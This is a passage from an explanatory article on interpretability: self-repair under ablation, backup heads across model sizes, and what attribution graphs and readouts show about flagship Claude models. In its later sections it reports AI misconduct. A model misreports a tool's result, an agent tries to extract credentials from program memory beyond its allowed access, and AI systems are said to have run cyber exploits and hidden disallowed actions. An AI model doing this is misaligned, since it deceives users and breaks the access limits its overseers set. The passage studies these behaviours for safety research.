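Wang and colleagues noticed backup heads in GPT-2 Small and suspected they were caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model showed self-repair despite being trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it, though dropout may still increase redundancy. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) describes dropping and swapping layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The middle layers tolerated this well in both families,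 and GPT-2 tolerated it better, which the researchers tentatively attribute to dropout and to GPT-2's smaller layers.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single attention heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary training text. They defined self-repair as the gap between the change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

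They found repair in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models of up to 7 billion parameters, mostly for heads in the later layers. The repair was incomplete on average and varied enormously from one token to the next. On some tokens the model did better without the head. They did not report a trend with model size.

Part of the repair involves no component at all. Before computing logits, a model divides the final residual stream by a factor proportional to its overall magnitude, a step called layer normalisation. If $S$ is that factor in the normal run and $S'$ the factor after an ablation, then for a head in the last layer

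$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so $S/S'$ is above 1 and the division amplifies whatever remains. With a ratio of 1.02, a logit of 10 gains 0.2. Rushing and Nanda put the average recovery from this source at around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat that as a rough indication, since they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average.

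Erasure neurons, which are MLP neurons that partly cancel what an earlier component wrote, account for another part of the repair. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a neuron responding to it subtracts $0.7x$, the net effect is $0.3x$. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by $0.3x$ instead of $x$, and the repair is $0.7x$. On over 40% of the tokens examined in Llama-7B, the single most helpful neuron in the last MLP repaired at least 10% of one head's effect. Which neurons did this depended on the prompt.

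Rushing and Nanda were not very worried about the effect of repair on circuit discovery. A few components matter far more than the rest, so partial repair rarely changes which ones a search keeps, although it can cause the search to misclassify borderline components. They also noticed informally that induction heads didn't seem to get repaired. Repair on one task may therefore be a poor guide to repair on another.

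### Finding backups by removing the main circuit first

Ablating components one at a time in an intact model is unlikely to reveal a backup, because the backup isn't yet doing anything. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that if a backup is completely dormant, its activity, its gradient and the effect of ablating it can all be identical to those of an irrelevant component. Their method ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a known main circuit, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows.

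Earlier work on the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 Small identified three main name-mover heads and eight backups. When a later test removed the three main heads, the margin between the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

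The method separated backup heads from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads, which damaged the model by a similar amount, the score fell to about 0.40. The result therefore depends on which circuit is missing, not just on how much the model is damaged.

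They then held the method's top eight heads at their normal outputs so that those heads could not respond to the loss, and the margin fell by a further 0.90. This is the most direct evidence that those heads produce the repair.

Outside IOI the results are weaker. The ranking agreed with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests on four kinds of circuit in GPT-2 Small, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues used the method to complete induction circuits in eight other models. It beat random heads in all eight, but beat the obvious alternative, the model's next-strongest induction heads, in only five. The method also requires a researcher to supply the main circuit first.

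### Repair as a standing opposition

Gong and colleagues describe backups as components that become active after another component is lost. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue instead that the response was already active and that ablation only releases it. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict.

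Instead of deleting these core neurons, they varied their signal by a dose $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ a neuron has its normal value, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has the value it would take on the matching statement of the opposite kind. At $\lambda = 0$ it sits midway between the two and carries no information about the verdict. They then measured how much each of 81 downstream components supported the verdict at each dose, and fitted a straight line:

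$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the component's contribution when the core neurons carry no signal, and $\gamma_r$ is the slope of its response to them. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, which opposes the signal, and one with a positive slope is a relay, which passes it on. Of the 81 components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at doses halfway between, with a typical error of 9% of a component's range. A backup that switched on only past some threshold would have produced a bend instead of a straight line.

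The disagreement with Gong and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because a component can support the answer and still have a negative slope. One with $\text{own}_r = 1.2$ and $\gamma_r = -0.6$ contributes 0.6 in the normal run and 1.2 when the signal is gone, much as a backup would. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the IOI heads in GPT-2 Small. Seven of the ten they could test followed the line, all with negative slopes. Gong and colleagues likewise found that their backups responded gradually as they removed more of the main heads.

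Ahmad and colleagues differ from Rushing and Nanda on layer normalisation, attributing at most 4.5% of the response to it. The different interventions probably explain much of the gap. Ahmad and colleagues replaced a signal with its opposite, which need not shrink the residual stream the way deleting a head does.

Their evidence comes from one task, measured at a single token, and from components selected for having weights that pointed to words for truth or falsehood. The four models come from four different families, so the study doesn't show how counterweights change with model size.

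### Repair as models grow

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues supply the only direct comparison across sizes of one family. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), they used the IOI task on six Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, with four OPT models from Meta as a partial check. They damaged the heads that find and copy the right name, then accounted for the result as

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

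where $D$ is the direct contribution they removed and $H$ is the drop they measured in the margin. The difference is repair, split into three sources. $R$ comes from copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of the name the model is about to output and so act as counterweights. $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of normalisation.

To make the models comparable, they adjusted the damage until every model lost about 0.8 logits of direct contribution, and tested on 2,000 fresh prompts. They repeated the test with the main backup heads held at their normal outputs, then with the copy-suppression heads held as well. In the table, a negative drop means the margin rose, and the share repaired is $(D - H)/D$.

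| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Measured drop | Share repaired | Drop with backups held | Drop with backups and suppression held | Backup heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.08 | 0.73 | 9 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | −0.13 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.35 | 0.46 | 14 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.32 | 1.77 | 19 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.68 | 0.91 | 32 |
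| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 0.88 | 1.02 | 34 |

Within Pythia, net self-repair falls with model size. The three smallest models recovered more than the whole loss, while the two largest recovered about a third. Two other comparisons showed the same trend. At an estimated loss of 0.5 logits in every model, the 410M model recovered all of it and the 12B model about a quarter. When the researchers instead ablated the ten strongest heads in each model, without matching the loss across models, repair fell from about 80% at 410M to about 29% at 12B.

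The form of repair also changes with model size. The 410M model recovered mostly through weaker suppression, and the 1B and 1.4B models through other attention heads. In the 12B model, suppression, attention, MLPs and normalisation each supplied less than 0.1 logits. The smallest model had more suppression to release, about 25% of its normal margin compared with 5% at 12B. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models overshoot in their middle layers and need later heads to correct the overshoot. Their measurements during training fit this idea but don't establish it.

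The larger models still have backup heads. Holding the 12B model's 34 backup heads fixed raised the drop by 0.30, though the net response of all its undamaged heads was only 0.07, perhaps because some of them responded in opposite directions. The 410M model has only 9 backup heads, but the 12B model has nearly four times as many heads in total, so backups make up about 2% of the heads in both.

The same correction applies to parallel pathways. The researchers identified 98 name-retrieving heads in the 410M model and 389 in the 12B model, roughly a quarter of all heads in each. On this task, the larger model has more heads doing the same kind of work, but they don't make up a larger share of its heads.

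The 1B row shows how one form of redundancy can hide another. Holding the model's one main backup head barely changed the result, but also holding the suppression heads raised the drop from −0.13 to 0.82. The suppression heads had apparently taken over the repair once the backup head could not respond.

This answer rests on six models, one kind of sentence and one training run for each size. The error bars cover variation between prompts but not between retrained copies, so the sharp fall between 1.4B and 2.8B could be partly chance. The OPT results partly agree. Suppression repaired less of the damage as those models grew, and when the researchers stored the damaged heads' weights in 4 bits, the share of the loss that reached the output rose from 41% in the smallest OPT model to 98% in the largest. But repair was still substantial in both of these models when the researchers removed heads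 outright, though that comparison didn't match the damage. The analyses of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 XL each cover a single size.

By contrast, Makou and colleagues found that circuits extracted from larger Pythia models overlap less, which suggests that redundancy increases with size. But the two studies measured different things. Low overlap means that many sets of connections can each do the job alone, while Gupta and colleagues measured how the rest of the model responds when one set stops working. A larger model could have more interchangeable sets of connections and still compensate less when one fails.

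At the level of whole layers, even which of two models looks more redundant can depend on the test. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, removed three layers from Qwen3-8B and from Llama-3.1-8B and recorded the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. When Garcia chose layers that could swap positions without much harm, perplexity rose by 10% in Qwen and 40% in Llama. When Garcia chose layers that could stand in for each other, it rose by 48% in Qwen and 39% in Llama. Qwen looks far more redundant than Llama by the first test but slightly less redundant by the second.

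### Consequences for tests on a flagship

An ablation that confirms a mechanism in a small model may have little effect in the flagship, even if the flagship has the mechanism too. The flagship may have a strong parallel route, or its self-repair may be stronger because more of its components compensate for the loss. A failed replication is therefore weak evidence that the flagship lacks the mechanism.

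On IOI, the error would go the other way. Damage of 0.8 logits left the 410M model's margin intact but reduced the 12B model's by 0.58. A researcher who tested the smaller model first might have dismissed heads that matter in both. Nobody has measured the trend on a task such as recalling a capital city, or in a flagship-sized model.

Even the size of an ablation doesn't carry over between models. Suppose a neuron in one model has an activity of 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, well past its normal value for a false statement. If the matching neuron in a larger sibling has an activity of 3 on true statements and −3 on false ones, setting it to zero gives a dose of 0, which only removes the signal.

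Redundancy also limits what a pruned circuit contains. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes as an OR gate when either one is enough. A search that favors small circuits that reproduce the model's output keeps only one route of each gate, because the other adds size without improving the match. In GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit, deleting one edge of an OR gate had little effect on the output, and the edges feeding a gate came almost entirely from heads with the same function.

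Such a circuit can describe the intact model accurately but be wrong about how the model behaves once heads are removed. Gong and colleagues measured this by comparing how the full model and the circuit alone responded to losing the three main heads. The gap was 0.47 for the main circuit and 0.24 after they added the eight heads their method found. An engineer who wanted to disable a behaviour in a flagship would need to account for such extra heads, and a trace of the small sibling might contain none of them.

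Attribution graphs can also miss redundancy. Two pathways that are active together should both appear, as Haiku's shortcut does beside the "Texas" step. A dormant backup has little influence on the output, so pruning is likely to remove it. The graph also holds attention patterns and normalisation fixed, so it can't represent a head that attends elsewhere after an ablation, or the amplification when the residual stream shrinks. Ameisen and colleagues found growing disagreement between Haiku and its local replacement model many layers after a disturbance, and some of it may be self-repair of this kind.

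Researchers can reduce these problems by removing several components together, by holding the components likely to compensate at their normal values, and by measuring the strength of an intervention relative to the component's normal range in each model. They can also favour tests that predict a particular new answer. Self-repair can make a suppressed "Texas" feature look unimportant, but it tends to restore the original answer, "Austin", and would not explain a change to "Sacramento". If replacing the "Texas" feature with a "California" one made an Opus model answer "Sacramento", that would therefore be good evidence that the model has a pathway through the state, even if it also has a lot of redundancy.

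## What direct traces of flagship models show

Swapping "Texas" for "California" inside an Opus model would first require a tool that splits the model's activity into features. Anthropic has built one for Claude Opus 4.6, its flagship in February 2026. In the model's system card, the safety report published with its release, Anthropic describes computing attribution graphs on "some transcripts of interest" while investigating odd behaviour. These graphs trace a flagship directly, without inference from a smaller model. Anthropic gives enough detail to judge two of the cases.

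### A wrong answer learned in training

While reviewing Opus 4.6's training, Anthropic found episodes in which the model's written reasoning switched back and forth between two answers, which the company calls "answer thrashing". In one example, the model was finding the area of a triangle and reached $-\tfrac{1}{2}S = -12$, so $S = 24$, but it kept writing 48 and at one point wrote that a demon was to blame. Its final response worked out 24 correctly and then gave 48 as the answer.

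The right answer to this problem is 24, but the answer key was wrong, so the model had earned more reward in training for writing 48. Anthropic used an attribution graph to trace the written "48" back to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was reading the problem. The researchers also used an activation oracle, a copy of Opus 4.6 that they had fine-tuned to describe in words the activity at one token. For a token in the problem statement, the oracle's description included the phrase "the standard answer is 48".

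The transcript alone doesn't rule out that the model made an arithmetic slip, or that it wrote 48 once by chance and then copied itself. A "say 48" feature that is active before the model has written anything is evidence against both explanations. However, Anthropic reports no intervention on this graph. The natural test would be to suppress "say 48" and check whether the model settles on 24. Without that test, the graph is still a hypothesis, but it is well supported because the faulty answer key independently explains where the memory came from.

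A trace of a Haiku model would probably have missed this. A smaller model would have the same conflict only if Anthropic had trained it on the same problem with the same wrong answer key and it had memorised the answer. When a strange behaviour comes from one model's training history, researchers have to look inside that model.

### A tool result that the model misreported

In automated tests, Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported what a software tool had returned. In one test, the tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, but the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. An initial analysis found features related to bugs and deception, so Anthropic investigated whether the model was misreporting on purpose.

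The attribution graph showed two competing routes to the number. One ran from the tool's result through a feature for numbers ending in 92. The other ran from an answer the model had worked out while reading the question, before it called the tool, through a feature for numbers ending in 91. The second route was stronger. Anthropic concluded that the false report came from this earlier calculation and not from an intention to deceive.

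Features for deception and false information were active on the tokens after 491, too late to have caused the model to write that number. The oracle also described the activity there as deceptive. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced lines such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic interprets this as the model recognising the discrepancy after giving the wrong report.

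The graph is better evidence for where 491 came from than for why that route determined the answer. A model that generally tends to cover up surprising tool results could do so by attending to its own answer, and its graph might look much the same. Anthropic published only a schematic of the graph and reports no interventions on it, so the innocent explanation is likely but not established.

A small sibling could also have been a misleading proxy here, because the misreport depended on the model being good enough at mental arithmetic to work out 491 while it read. A model that couldn't do this would have had only the tool's output, 492, and would have reported it truthfully.

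### What Anthropic disclosed about the tracing tool

Anthropic built the Opus 4.6 graphs on "weakly causal crosscoders", which are related to cross-layer transcoders and also have features that span several layers. It refers readers to its earlier work for the method, and its account of the methods doesn't include the crosscoders' dictionary size or reconstruction error, both of which Ameisen and colleagues published for Haiku. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of Opus 4.6's computation the graphs leave out, or whether they leave out more than the Haiku graphs did.

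Most of the other work on Opus 4.6's internals used a simpler tool, a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic trained it on one post-training snapshot and checked that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots.

### The carrot couplet in Haiku and Opus 4.6

Anthropic doesn't compare the graphs for 48 and 491 with a Haiku trace, so they can't show whether the two models compute in the same way. Another example comes closer to a matched comparison. Anthropic applied the activation oracle to Opus 4.6 at the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the token where Haiku's features for "rabbit" had been active. The oracle described the text as a humorous children's verse and predicted a punchline about a rabbit.

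This is weaker evidence of a plan than the evidence for Haiku, where interventions on the "rabbit" features confirmed the plan. For Opus 4.6 there is only the oracle's description. The oracle also produced rough paraphrases of the first line, such as "He grabbed the carrot in a hurry". If the activity at the line break encoded only that a rhyme about a carrot was under way, the oracle, itself a capable language model, could have added the rabbit. Anthropic later warned that descriptions of this kind may include invented details.

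The couplet may also have been in Opus 4.6's training data, since Lindsey and colleagues published it in March 2025 and the model's web data ran to May 2025. If so, the model could complete it from memory without planning. Using a new couplet, with an intervention at the line break, would avoid both problems.

Researchers have made stricter comparisons on open models, but Hanna and Ameisen's traces of Qwen-3 stopped well short of that family's flagship.

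In both Haiku and Opus 4.6, an answer can be present well before the model writes it. Haiku had "rabbit" ready at the line break, and Opus 4.6 had 491 ready before it called the tool. Both models can have two routes to an answer at once, as Haiku did on the Dallas prompt. Their number features also look related, since Haiku had features for the last digit of a sum and Opus 4.6 had features for the last two digits of a result.

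These similarities make it more plausible that traces of Haiku describe something general about Claude models. But they come from different prompts and tools, and from cases that researchers chose to publish. They are also similarities between labels that people gave to features. They fit the weakest useful version of the proxy argument, in which a small model suggests what kinds of mechanism to expect, but they don't show whether any particular circuit is the same.

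### Reading a concept and tracing its effects

The oracle and the sparse autoencoder both produce readouts, which show which concepts are present in a model's activity at some point. A circuit also includes what caused a concept and what it affected. In the case of the altered tool result, the readouts raised the suspicion of deception, but researchers needed a graph to find where the number had come from.

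In later system cards, Anthropic has relied on readouts and steering. For Claude Mythos Preview, which had a limited release in April 2026, Anthropic lists its methods as sparse autoencoder features, vectors for emotions and personality traits, steering, and a renamed version of the oracle called an activation verbalizer. It sometimes also used gradients to estimate how strongly a feature influenced the output. Unlike readouts, these estimates concern a feature's effect, but they leave out the steps between the feature and the output. For Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, Anthropic used autoencoder features, probes, steering and another tool that describes activity in words. Neither card's analysis of model internals includes attribution graphs.

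An episode with an early version of Mythos Preview shows how a feature readout can mislead when the feature's effects haven't been tested. A user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials. It searched for them and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search, which could suggest that the feature was driving the search.

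Anthropic then varied the feature's strength. Suppressing it made the model search for credentials less, because the model carried on with the task by ordinary means without considering the risky route. Amplifying it also made the model search less, because the model often stopped and refused. The researchers suggest that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative association with it. They could not have predicted either result just from knowing that the feature was active.

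The same investigation also found that the effects of individual features on behaviour often changed during post-training. If a feature's effect can change between two snapshots of one model, finding features with the same label in a small sibling and a flagship is weak evidence that they have the same effect in both.

Steering has its own weaknesses as a test. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.8's internal representations of being tested, misaligned behaviour increased. Control vectors with no relevant meaning, such as one made from sentences about a train arriving or leaving, increased it too, but by less. The steering also made the model's output worse in general, so only part of the increase can be attributed to the model being less aware of the test.

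### Why readouts became more common

Researchers can analyze far more text with readouts than by tracing circuits. If a circuit takes two hours of human work, tracing one for each of 10,000 episodes would take one person about ten years. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and turned the model's activity at 50 random tokens in each into short descriptions. A classifier then checked the descriptions for signs that the model was thinking about whoever would grade its work. In about 5% of episodes, it found such signs even though neither the prompt nor the model's written output mentioned grading. Anthropic doesn't yet trust the pipeline to give precise rates.

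*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes a change in priorities at Anthropic's interpretability team. The team's main aim had been to understand models fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favours work that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce, while translating internal activity into text was working better and had become the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

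One of Lindsey's reasons suggests that smaller models in the same family are worse proxies for the flagship. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the strongest models do more of their thinking internally, smaller models are least likely to share the behaviour that most needs explaining.

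Demand for something like a circuit on the flagship may still survive the change of priorities, even if the aim of mapping whole models does not. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions. Anthropic wants to know why, and a readout alone can't establish the cause.

In December 2025, members of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team described a move similar to that of Anthropic's team. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that over the previous year they had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific safety problems directly.

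Researchers can directly measure which concepts are present in flagships released after Opus 4.6, but claims about the steps that lead from a prompt to an answer in these models still rest largely on traces of smaller or older models.

### Tools that need no dictionary

Direct tracing would be easier if researchers didn't have to train a large dictionary for every model. Ameisen and colleagues suggested building graphs from the model's own neurons instead. This would also simplify comparisons between sibling models, because a difference between two graphs couldn't come from the random seed or the size of a dictionary.

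However, using neurons brings back the problem of superposition, which dictionaries were meant to solve. Neurons in a small model and a flagship wouldn't correspond one to one either, so researchers would still have to match them by role.

Another option is a lens, a fixed mathematical map from a model's activity at some layer to human-readable concepts. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improvement to its Jacobian lens, which it builds by averaging derivatives over many positions in text. The derivatives at some positions are noisy and spoil the average. The improved version sorts the activity at each layer into clusters, fits a separate map to each cluster, and combines the maps with weights that mostly discard the bad ones. In Anthropic's tests, it recovered intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. Anthropic asks readers to treat these early results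 like remarks at a lab meeting.

On the Dallas prompt, a lens like this might find "Texas" in the middle layers of a flagship with far less work than a CLT would take. But the lens is still a readout, so researchers would have to intervene to find out whether the model's answer depended on "Texas".

### Reasons to keep studying small models

Outsiders can't open up Claude or GPT models, so most researchers can trace only open models. New methods also tend to appear first on small open models. For example, the Haiku graphs treat attention as frozen, so they don't explain why the model attends from one position to another. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) presents a tracing tool that addresses this, using work by the research group OpenMOSS. Its graphs have extra nodes for attention, each with a list of the features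 that made the model attend as it did. On a multiple-choice question, such a graph could in principle show how a model picks out the right option, which the Haiku graphs could not.

The tool runs on Qwen3-1.7B and is demonstrated on the Dallas prompt. Qwen3-1.7B is one of the two small Qwen-3 models that never chose "an" in Hanna and Ameisen's tests, so the most complete open graphs describe a model that lacks, or seldom uses, the planning that makes larger models interesting. These graphs are useful for improving the method and for studying simple mechanisms that most models share, but of little use for studying planning.

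Small and artificial systems also allow tests with known answers. Lin and colleagues mention a benchmark of 16,000 synthetic features that lets researchers check whether a sparse autoencoder recovers the true features. Nobody knows the true features of a flagship, so researchers can't run this check on one. The same update describes a newcomer's draft replication of Anthropic's work on emotion concepts, using six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Attempts like this can show which findings on Claude hold for language models in general.

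Researchers can also use small-model traces to decide where to look in a flagship model. When Anthropic examined the carrot couplet in Opus 4.6, it had many layers and tokens to choose from. It looked at the line break because the rhyme had appeared there in the trace of Haiku.
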